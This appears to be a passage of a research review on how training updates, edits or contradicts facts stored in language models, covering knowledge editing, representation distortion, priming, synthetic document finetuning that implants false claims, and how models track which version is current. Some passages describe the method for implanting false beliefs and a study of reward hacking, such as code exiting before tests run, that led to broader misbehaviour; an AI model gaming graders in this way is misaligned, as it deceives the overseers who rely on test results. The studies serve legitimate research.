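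The correlations probably overstate CLaRE's performance, because the researchers chose pairs that cover a wide range of effects, and these are easier to rank than pairs drawn at random. For Llama 3, the correlations with a measure of the shift in all scores are 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results, but 0.62 to 0.71 in a separate analysis of the layers, which the researchers describe as using the same pairs. Both ranges are well above GradSim's.

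The way these particular methods work also gives a reason to expect CLaRE to do well on them. ROME and its successors change a weight matrix so that it gives a new output for one subject's internal state, and any other subject with a similar state gets part of the same change. CLaRE measures nearly the quantity these methods use, so its success doesn't show that it would predict the effects of training on documents, which changes many layers at once. A shift in probability also isn't necessarily harmful, since it may make a correct answer more likely.

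### Distorted representations

GradSim and CLaRE compare facts in pairs, but Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, argue that an edit can damage a whole structure. Language models often represent related things in an orderly way. For example, the months of the year form a ring when researchers plot a model's internal states for them in two or three dimensions. On this account, an edit that moves one month to the wrong place bends or breaks the ring, which damages every fact that depends on it.

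To test this, they built a small artificial world of 2,048 numbered entities. They arranged the entities in three rings, each in a different random order. Within each ring, an entity has eight relations, to the neighbours one to four places away in either direction. A typical fact states that entity 567 is one place clockwise from entity 1154 in ring I. They then trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on random walks through these facts and tested it in three ways:

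- **Direct recall** covers facts in the training text.
- **Logical inference** covers facts that the training text gave only in reverse.
- **Compositional inference** chains two relations, such as the neighbour of a neighbour.

Before any edit, the model scored 94 to 99% on direct recall, about the same on logical inference, and 79 to 94% on compositional inference. Plots of its internal states showed the rings, so it had learned both the individual facts and the layout.

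The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour between one and four places from the true one, with 25 edits at each distance. They measured distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities' internal states before and after the edit:

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F}$$

D_∅ is the table of distances in the original model, and D_* is the table in the edited model. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. R is zero if every distance stays the same.

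| Places moved | Direct recall, edited ring | Direct recall, ring the edit didn't involve | Compositional inference, edited ring | Distortion R, edited ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −5.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −67.0 | −73.2 | 21.9 |
| 3 | −77.1 | −76.1 | −80.4 | 26.2 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −77.9 | −80.6 | 27.9 |

Moving an entity by one place in a single edit did little harm, but moving it by two places destroyed most of what the model had learned, including in a ring that the edit didn't change.

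Even when the researchers used ROME to correct facts that the model had got wrong, direct recall fell by 22 points on average. Across these edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

Corrections made with newer editing methods lowered recall less, and PMET lowered it by only 2 points in the uninvolved ring. But after a false edit of four places, recall in the edited ring still fell by 55 points with PMET, 63 with AlphaEdit and 69 with MEMIT.

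These methods also weaken the case for distortion as the cause. MEMIT's four-place edits lowered recall about as much as ROME's two-place edits, with less than half the distortion (8.8 compared with 21.9). For PMET, distortion didn't increase beyond two places, though the paper describes the relationship with distance as robust for every method. The measure is also crude, because R would rise even if an edit moved all the entities further apart without changing the shape of the ring.

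### From edited toy models to training on documents

Nishi and colleagues made similar edits to pretrained models. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the months into Llama 3 8B Instruct, such as that eight months after January is August, July or June instead of September. The further the false answer was from the true one, the more distorted the ring of months became and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU exam. Mamba 2.8B, a model with a different architecture, showed the same distortion, but they couldn't test it on MMLU-Redux because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

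The researchers also used ROME to make false edits to the countries of 25 European cities in GPT-2 XL. Moving a city to the country furthest away in the model's internal layout caused about 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest, a far smaller difference than in the toy model. They call this result preliminary and don't claim to have proved that distortion causes the loss of accuracy.

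If the account held for the driver directive, changing a retention period from one year to two should do less harm than changing it to ten, assuming the model represents these numbers in order. But a toy model edited by ROME is a poor guide to the size of the effect. It used only 24 numbers to represent each token, which left little room to keep its 2,048 entities separate. ROME also changes one layer as much as needed to produce the new answer, whereas training on documents spreads small changes over many layers. And a false neighbour in a ring, like many invented revisions, conflicts with the entity's other relations. Nobody seems to have trained the same toy model on new text that states the changed fact and measured the rings again for comparison.

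*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about training because its experiments used ordinary finetuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on real questions, paired with their answers. It could already answer half of them correctly. As it learned the unfamiliar half, its accuracy on other questions it had reliably answered before fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they trained it only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at 96%. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern. The new facts contradicted nothing, so these results concern adding facts rather than revising them.

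To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They also mixed the two styles, and measured how closely the original model's internal states for each kind of name resembled its states for real cities. After training on 10,000 such facts, the results were:

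| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

When the model learned a million new facts, its score fell about 39 points if the subjects had realistic names and no more than 4 if they had random labels. A lack of space doesn't easily explain this difference, because the model learned all the new facts in both cases. The kind of answer mattered little. When invented names or random labels replaced countries as the answers, the score still fell 38 to 41 points for subjects with realistic names and 4 for subjects with random labels.

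The internal states for known places also changed more when the new names were realistic. The average change in their direction, measured as one minus the cosine, reached about 11%, compared with 5% for random labels. Ordinary training can therefore disturb representations of things the training text never mentions, although much less than ROME did in the toy model. Penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities kept the change in direction at about 5% even with realistic names.

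### Priming

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly tested whether a model kept an answer it already knew. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tracked where else a single new word would appear. After training on a short text that associates joy with the colour vermilion, a model began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

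The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts. Each text ends with one of twelve keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods), with 110 texts per keyword. The texts range from true facts through fantastical stories and deliberate falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. Most don't revise a particular fact, but the falsehoods contradict common knowledge.

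Sun and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each text. They inserted the text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, alongside seven ordinary examples in each. They then gave the model prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and calculated how much more probable the keyword had become:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

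A score of 1 means no priming. The same ratio, calculated for the original text, measures how well the model memorised it.

The probability that the model gave to the keyword in its original text was the best predictor of priming among eight measurements that the researchers took before training. The text usually caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it were weaker predictors. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, which are all now old models.

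The pattern also held among the 110 texts for the same keyword. These texts share the same test prompts and starting probabilities, so a rare word's probability having more room to rise can't explain the pattern.

In the smallest PaLM 2 model, the relationship appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, so a text about vermilion affected answers about colours far more than answers about countries or jobs. It was also weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

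By this rule, the correction to the driver directive shouldn't cause much priming in a model that gives "deux" a probability of 0.02. In a model that gives it a probability of 0.0005, "deux" might begin to appear in answers about other periods, such as the four months over which employers average working time. None of the twelve keywords Sun and colleagues tested was a number, so this prediction goes beyond their results.

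### Two ways to reduce priming

If a surprising keyword causes priming, making it less surprising should reduce the effect. Sun and colleagues tested this with "stepping-stone" rewriting. One text says that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first mentions a bright red-orange colour, then adds that "vermilion" is the more accurate word, which makes the keyword much easier to predict. The corrected directive might similarly say that the old one-year minimum for keeping records has doubled, so employers must keep them for two years.

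For each keyword, the researchers rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming, 48 texts in all. Stepping stones reduced priming more than either simple paraphrases or texts that spelled out the claim's consequences.

Their other method, ignore-k, changes the weight update instead of the training text. After training, they compared the new weights with the old ones and reset the 8% that had changed most. They discovered the method by accident while testing the more common practice of keeping only the largest changes. Resetting 4% had only a mild effect.

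The median reductions in the priming score were:

| Method | PaLM 2 XS | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Ignore-k | 96% | 70% | 50% |

The models still memorised the original texts with both methods, and ignore-k didn't harm PaLM 2's predictions on Wikipedia text. But the score is a ratio, so a keyword that had become a hundred times more probable would still be fifty times more probable after a 50% cut. The score also measures only the keyword, and the researchers didn't check related words. After a stepping-stone rewrite, a model might start calling sand red-orange instead. Memorising a text is also a weaker test than using the fact it contains, which matters to any developer who wants the model to adopt the revision.

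Ignore-k's success resembles Palit and colleagues' result with OLMo, in which removing the strongest direction from an update restored most of the lost facts. In both cases, the largest part of the change seems to cause much of the damage, while the smaller parts carry much of the new information. But the two operations differ, and Sun and colleagues say they don't know why ignore-k works.

### What each explanation predicts

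The explanations give a developer different information before an update:

| Explanation | What to measure | What it predicts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Similarity of two facts' gradients or internal states | Which facts will move together | Knowledge editing, and finetuning on facts that contradict nothing |
| Distorted representations | Distance between the old and new answers in the model's internal layout | How much general damage an edit will do | Knowledge editing, mostly in a toy model |
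| Priming | Probability of the new word before training | How far that word will spread within its theme | Ordinary training on one short text at a time |

None of them predicts everything that matters. The keyword's probability can flag a document that may change other facts, but not which facts are at risk. Similarity can be used to identify those facts but, as the negation example shows, not to judge whether a change to them would be right.

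They could still be aspects of one process. The clearest case is the model's last layer, which multiplies the internal state h by a weight matrix to get the scores. One training step on prompt A changes the scores after prompt B by

$$\Delta z_B = -\eta\,(h_A \cdot h_B)\,(p_A - e_A)$$

The overlap between the two internal states determines how much of the change reaches B, and the error on A determines which words' probabilities change. Kaplan and colleagues derive a similar division into two factors for a model's memory as a whole.

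Suppose that both states have length 1, their overlap is 0.7, and a step raises the score of "deux" by 1 on the question about records. The score of "deux" then rises by 0.7 on the question about averaging working time. It may overtake the correct answer, "quatre", if "quatre" was ahead by 0.5, but not if it was ahead by 3. On a question with an overlap of 0.1, the score of "deux" rises by only 0.1.

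This would account for several of the results. A negated question has nearly the same internal state as the original, so the model gives it the same new answer. The same leakage would lead the model to give "Syria" as DiCaprio's language and vermilion as the color of sand. It could also distort representations. The formula treats the internal states as fixed, but a change in an early layer alters the states that later layers receive. If part of that change reaches other subjects, their states shift too, which distorts the ring.

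This explanation doesn't fit other results as well. A single training step raises the score of a word with a probability of one in a thousand by almost exactly as much as that of a word with a probability of one in a hundred thousand, so it can't explain why the rarer word should cause more priming. The total change might, because the first word's score has to rise by about 6.9 to reach a probability of one half, while the second's has to rise by about 11.5. Sun and colleagues tested this idea by checking whether priming grew along with memorisation during the first five training steps. It did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

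Kaplan and colleagues' theory also doesn't match the size of the losses. The model lost 4 points after learning a million random labels and 10 points after learning ten thousand realistic names. In the theory, interference grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. Given the similarities the researchers measured, the random labels should have interfered at least twenty times as much as the names. All internal states may have something in common that inflates the raw similarities without causing interference. The researchers present their theory as qualitative, able to predict which facts are affected more but not by how much.

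The theory also implies that facts a model has learned less firmly should be easier to change. Kaplan and colleagues found this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where accuracy fell by 21 points on facts the model had sometimes answered correctly and by 13 points on facts it had always answered correctly. In FACTPROP, however, facts with popular answers flipped most often. Both results could be true if popular answers are associated with greater overlap, but neither study measured overlap and popularity together.

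## How firmly the new version is held and what remains of the old

After training on the corrigendum, a model might answer "at least two years" whenever someone asks how long a haulier must keep working-time records. The answer is correct, but it doesn't show how the model will behave elsewhere. The new version might guide everything the model writes about these records, or the model might have learned only how to answer that question. It might go back to answering "one year" as soon as a user objects. It might also treat the two-year rule as part of a fiction and answer accordingly.

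Researchers have mostly studied this by training models on claims they know to be false, because any support a model then gives such a claim probably comes from that training.

### How synthetic document finetuning works

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it mainly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights. One of their invented claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F. The method has five steps:

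1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity follows a different law, for example, the description can explain whether a year still has the same length.
2. A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then thinks of specific documents of each type and writes them.
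3. A language model criticises and revises the drafts.
4. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. The loss ignores the tag.
5. They train a finished chat model on the mixture with LoRA and the usual next-token loss. A standard run uses 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages.

The fourth step limits a side effect that resembles priming. Without it, the trained models sometimes mentioned the implanted subject in answers to distantly related questions. The tag lets a model learn the claim while making it less likely to bring up the subject when the tag is absent.

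The implanted claims usually took hold only after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Few real revisions are backed by that many, and the corrigendum to the driver directive is just a short notice. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as generating new ones.

When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents (40,000) from more distinct prompts, the models' answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models got much better at using the claim in contexts only distantly related to it. Consistent documents that stated the claim clearly also worked better than vague ones, while the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference.

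### Three tests of depth

Slocum and colleagues call the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge its belief depth. They tested 24 claims of four kinds:

- Nine were blatantly false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.
- Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air.
- Five were false versions of events from shortly before the end of the model's training data, such as Kansas voters approving an abortion amendment that they had in fact rejected.
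- Five concerned events after that date.

The false versions of recent events are most like revisions, because they contradict what the model learned without contradicting basic science. Claims about later events are closer to additions, because they contradict nothing in the training data. They are also not all false, since the published list includes the June 2025 attacks on two Minnesota lawmakers, which did happen.

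The researchers compared synthetic document finetuning with two alternatives. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before a conversation. It was the most effective of 20 written to make the claim convincing. The second was AlphaEdit, the knowledge editing method from the earlier ripple-effect experiments.

The first test was whether the model used the claim in tasks only distantly related to it. After learning about the hotter ovens, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on the claim because hotter ovens may wear out sooner.

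For the second test, the researchers challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the error in a text supporting the claim, and having another model argue against it over four turns. They also gave Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens for thinking. More thinking did not consistently weaken its belief in the six claims they tested, and it changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

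The third test used linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal state, a, whether a statement is true:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top a + b)$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 true and false statements about which category a described thing belongs to, such as company, artist or plant. They counted how often a probe classified the implanted version as true and the original as false.

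The table summarises the results. The last row comes from a stricter probe, trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic document finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in distant contexts | Mostly successful | Mostly failed | Mostly successful, weaker for blatant falsehoods |
| Resistance to challenge | Often gave way | Failed | Mostly held, except for some blatant falsehoods |
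| Ordinary probe | Resembled true statements | Weak | Resembled true statements, except for the most blatant falsehoods |
| Stricter probe | Detected | Detected | Detected, except for the most plausible claims |

Claims implanted with documents also carried over to other languages. The training documents were all in English, but the models followed the new version about as often when answering in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. This is encouraging for corrections published in only one language. Qin and colleagues' knowledge edits in Baichuan, by contrast, mostly failed to carry over between Chinese and English.

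Some of the scores can overstate how often a model used the new version. A language model classified each answer by the version it supported, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. If 36 of 100 answers followed the new version, 4 followed the old one and 60 were too vague to classify, the score would be 90%, although only 36 answers clearly used the new version.

The ordinary probe is also weak evidence by itself, because it gave high scores to claims that existed only in a system prompt, and the models often abandoned those claims when challenged.

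The stricter probe used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted at once. It detected none of the false claims about later events and only two of the five about earlier events. It detected most of the others, but a difference in the model's internal state doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly relied on this.

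*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found less transfer to distant contexts. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of directly related answers but not behaviour in downstream tasks or answers to loosely related questions. Changing a model's attitude to factory farming differs from changing a baking temperature and may need different training. Still, success with cakes and Roman concrete doesn't guarantee that every implanted claim will affect the decisions it should.

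### Why plausible claims held better

Results could be uneven even for a single model, as with the gravity claim. After training, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the same law, it correctly identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues tried to predict such failures before training. Asking the original model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 helped only a little. It worked better to give the model multiple-choice questions and measure how much probability it put on the false answers. On most tests, this measure accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims (r² near 0.6).

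On this evidence, the corrected directive should be among the easier revisions to implant, because two years is an ordinary period for keeping records and the change doesn't conflict with any general principle. A retraction that overturns a well-known scientific result would be harder to implant, even if the new version were true, because the measure reflects the probability the model assigned to the new version before the revision.

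Belief in the new version stayed level or grew with model size across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion weights. It was strong in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, after training on synthetic chats instead of documents. The researchers had developed their method on Llama, which may partly explain why it worked especially well there.

Contradictory evidence in context weakened the trained models' adherence to the false claims more than arguments did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version, the trained models often followed it. But for most kinds of claim, the untrained model followed a search result supporting the false version about as readily. A model's change of answer after reading a document is therefore weak evidence of how firmly it held the earlier answer.

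### Documents that warn they are false

A person warned that a document is false would usually not believe it. To test whether a warning has the same effect on a model in training, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified which parts were false.

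The warnings weakened the model's belief only in the blatantly false claims. It learned the more plausible ones about as well as before. The model had understood the warnings, since it easily identified the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them directly.

This is to be expected, because the training loss still rewards the model for predicting every sentence that asserts the claim. Unless the model learns to connect the claim with the warning, it may repeat the claim when the warning is absent.

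One kind of label did prevent the model from adopting the false claim. The researchers trained the model on synthetic chats with a system prompt stating that the claim was false and that the model must pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer gave the false version. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document worked only partly.

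These experiments are a worst case for retractions. Nearly all of the documents' text supported the claim rejected in the notice, while a typical retraction notice is short and explains what went wrong. The documents were more like a withdrawn paper that a website republishes in full under a "retracted" banner. Training a model on such a page could reinforce the withdrawn claims.

### Effects on neighbouring and unrelated beliefs

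The 24 claims show whether an implanted version spread as intended, but not what happened to other statements. In 2025, Vella Zarb used probes to examine those other statements in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. Each training run used documents supporting one of three invented claims: wrong baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or a world where the answers to sums depend on location.

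For each claim, the study used 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, their 20 negations and 20 unrelated controls. If astronomers had discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, for example, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The probe was simpler than the ones above. Its direction was the average internal state for true statements minus the average for false ones:

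$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The table gives the average probability of truth according to the probe, before and after training.

| Claim | Model | Claim itself | Likely consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Baking | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
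| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Location-dependent sums | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Location-dependent sums | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the smaller model, the likely consequences rose with all three claims, but the unrelated controls also moved. The controls were steadier in the larger model, but the likely consequences rose clearly for only one claim. Two models and three claims are too few to establish a general effect of size. The results do show that a change inside the models can spread too far or not far enough, the same two failures found in the ripple-effect experiments.

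Training on the false claims also made the probes worse at separating plain truths from plain falsehoods. In the 8B model, the average gap between them fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Vella Zarb attributes this to false information, because two neutral or truthful datasets left the gap almost unchanged. But training on worked maths solutions reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did, so a change in the kind of text could explain much of the drop.

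Statements with initial scores near 0 or 1 moved more than those near the middle, so a confident starting point did not make them harder to change. Random error can create a similar pattern, because an unusually low first measurement tends to rise when repeated. The controls showed no such trend, so error is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the probe rated the invented dwarf planet 94% likely to be real before the 3B model had read about it, so the score may reflect how plausible a sentence sounds as much as whether the model has learned it.

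Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a wider effect they call reality drift. They trained finished models on synthetic documents meant to instil a habit, such as concern for animal welfare. The documents mentioned invented organisations, which the models came to treat as real. Qwen3-14B also gave a 53% probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real, up from 3%. For Harry Potter, the probability rose from 1% to 55%.

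A masked tag like the one in Slocum and colleagues' method roughly halved this drift, lowering the average probability for well-known fictional things from 51.7% to 25.7%. The tag also weakened the habit the documents were meant to teach. These documents didn't revise facts, and the drift may also come from their many invented names, which a corrigendum would not contain.

### Whether the old version survives

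A model could hold the new version firmly and still retain the old one. If training had erased the one-year rule, the model would be no better at recovering it than a model that had never learned it. If training had only suppressed the rule, further training or an unusual question might bring it back. The model might also keep both versions and give one or the other depending on the question.

Supplying a revision in context can't erase what a model has learned, because the weights stay the same. The model's outputs may also reveal that a revision was supplied. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues detected in-context edits using only the ten highest next-token probabilities, with an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines the share of edits detected with the share of detections that are correct.

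Training on new documents often leaves the old version in the model too. While reasoning about cakes, the Qwen3-32B model trained on the false temperature mentioned that 350 °F was common advice, then chose 450 °F. The gravity model could still tell that the law it had been using was false. The facts that Palit and colleagues recovered in OLMo also suggest that old knowledge remains. The log-probability left on O'Neill and colleagues' forgotten facts is weaker evidence of this.

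An old association may also affect what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. For example, a model might write a program that exits before any tests can run. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate cheating with malice.

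Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, including in debates and under hostile prompts, so it seemed to have adopted the new view. Next, they trained it on coding tests that it could pass by cheating, and rewarded it for passing.

Models trained on the documents ended with misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 after learning to cheat, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without either the documents or a prompt with the same message. This suggests that the documents did not replace the old association. If they had, learning to cheat should have caused little wider harm. Using the prompt while the models learned to cheat did prevent the harm.

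The model may have kept the old association even though its answers changed. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may also have strengthened it by mentioning reward hacking so often. The cause is unclear because the model already misbehaved more in one test before the second round of training. When the documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the model didn't already have, the later training did bring out those views. The researchers conclude that adding an association works more predictably than overriding one. They studied only one model, and an attitude rather than a fact, but none of the usual belief tests had given any sign of the result.

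### How long implanted claims last

The old version can be a false claim that someone needs to remove. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) did an early study of how long such claims last, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*. They taught five fabricated facts to PaLM 8B, an older Google model. Each fact was a paragraph with several surprising keywords, such as a false date for the first mammals, and appeared in 200 different wordings. They then continued training the model on ordinary questions and instructions.

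The model could still predict many of the keywords after 10,000 further training steps. Even after ten presentations of a fact, it could still predict some of them. It forgot paragraphs faster if they used the same keywords in unsurprising ways or had their words in random order.

This seems to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' results, in which Qwen3-4B soon failed questions about the facts it had learned, but the two studies measured different things. The PaLM test supplied the words leading up to each keyword, so it tested memory for a passage more than the ability to use a fact. PaLM's later training also taught general tasks instead of a series of new facts, and each step used only two examples.

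The PaLM researchers nearly erased the fabricated facts by repeatedly keeping only the largest 15% of weight changes and resetting the rest, with little harm to the task the model was learning. This method works while the model is training on the false text, but it is less useful to a developer who discovers an error afterward, because there may be no record of the individual changes.

The obvious remedy is to train on the true version. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal* (Le-Cascarino, 2026), a student project, studied this in two phases, first implanting claims with synthetic documents and then trying to reverse them with text in different framings. The design suits the problem, but the outcome tables cover only 34 questions, so one answer changes a score by about three percentage points, and a comparison between framings uses even fewer answers.

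Direct answers alone are a poor measure of reversal. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with capitals, direct answers recovered but the decisions that depended on them did not. A stronger test would also compare the reversed model with one that had never learned the false claim. If the reversed model relearned the claim much faster than the other model learned it, some trace of it must have remained.

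### If models have no crisp beliefs

A more fundamental objection is that there may be no single answer to whether a model "really" believes the new version. The model may only have tendencies to respond in certain ways, which vary with the question, the setting and the role it is playing. It is hard to describe the gravity model any other way, because it both used the law and called it false.

Synthetic documents don't remove this problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers must check an implanted belief with essentially the same methods as any other belief. The model may still be playing a role, and its answer may depend on context.

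Different measures can even differ on what has changed. When Nutter and colleagues questioned Qwen3-14B directly, it was much more willing than before to call made-up things real. On their probes, the score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%, while the score for real things fell from 76% to 60%. Both measures showed a smaller gap between real and made-up things, but a researcher using only one would have described the damage differently.

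Researchers can at least check whether a test separates belief from pretence. Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that a claim was true. It scored well on open and multiple-choice questions, so those questions cannot separate belief from pretence. Its score dropped when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. For the subtle falsehoods and recent events, its score also dropped when a false answer would have harmed the user, while the model trained on the documents kept giving the false version more often than the pretending model did.

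A pretending model is therefore a useful control for any test of a revision. Facts learned in ordinary pretraining are another useful control, because a model can change even well-established answers under pressure or after a misleading search result. If a model abandons the two-year rule when a user objects, the developer should check whether it abandons the 48-hour limit just as easily. If it does, the problem may be how the model handles objections rather than how it learned the correction.

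## Whether a model can tell which version is current

Training often leaves a model with both versions of a fact. The wording alone, such as "at least one year" and "at least two years", doesn't show which version replaced the other, so the model needs another way to tell which is newer. The number of documents supporting each version is a poor guide, since outdated copies can outnumber corrected ones.

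Language models do not generally favor the newer version of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tested this on 8,746 real changes of office-holder, such as a new head of government or football coach. When the question contained no date, four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one 53 to 54% of the time. This is probably partly because the models had never learned who some of the later holders were.

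A model might tell versions apart by when it learned them, by how reliable their sources have been, or by dates and notices in the text.

### A trace of the order of training

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for signs that a model records when it learned something. They wrote questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't draw on what it had already learned about them. They split the people into six groups and finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, for five epochs each.

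They then asked the finished model a new kind of question about each person, such as what the string stands for, and averaged the model's internal states for each group. The six averages lay almost on a straight line on a chosen plane, in the order the model had learned the groups. The line ran in nearly the same direction in four separate runs with different data.

Averages can line up even when the individual cases overlap too much to separate. The researchers therefore trained probes to tell which of two groups a person came from, and tested them on people the probes had not seen. The probes told the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with neighbouring groups. Accuracy was about 85% in Llama-3.1-8B finetuned with LoRA.

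A probe can find information that the model itself never uses, so a further experiment tested whether the model could use it. A version finetuned in two stages was trained to answer which stage a string came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the strings left out of this extra training.

The signal seems to reflect the latest exposure more than the first. When the researchers trained again on an earlier group, that group's average moved to the recent end of the line. Training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its average further toward that end. But recency explains only part of the signal, because probes could still distinguish the first group from the last about 63% of the time after 30 more epochs on all six groups shuffled together, which made every group equally recent.

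The study shows that the signal exists, but not whether a model uses it to settle contradictions, because none of the six groups contradicted another. The researchers leave conflicting data to future work.

One of their side experiments gives some reason for doubt. In the main experiments, each person belonged to a single group, but a revising document usually concerns something already covered in the model's training data. When the researchers included every person in both training stages and varied only which questions appeared in each, probes could identify a particular question's stage only about 60% of the time. Further training on mixed data erased even that signal. The model apparently encodes when it was trained on a person better than when it was trained on a particular fact about them, and it would need the timing of particular facts to recognize a correction to one article of a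 directive.

Training order also often differs from publication order. Developers usually shuffle pretraining documents, so a model may be trained on a correction before the text it corrects. If repeating a fact later in training makes it look recent, a new crawl of an uncorrected page would make the old version look newer.

### Two versions learned together

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued pretraining four open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that contradicted the first about their university or employer. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model without the second biographies.

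They then worked out which word each layer would predict if it were the last. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions of both copies grew more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, predictions continued to grow more certain in the copy with one version of each fact but became less certain in the copy with two. In the other three models, the two copies also diverged only in the final layers.

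*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* located the choice in similar places for questions about real office-holders. When the internal state from one upper layer was copied while the model processed a question with a date, then inserted while it processed the same question without the date, the answer switched in 72 to 85% of the cases where the model had favoured the older holder.

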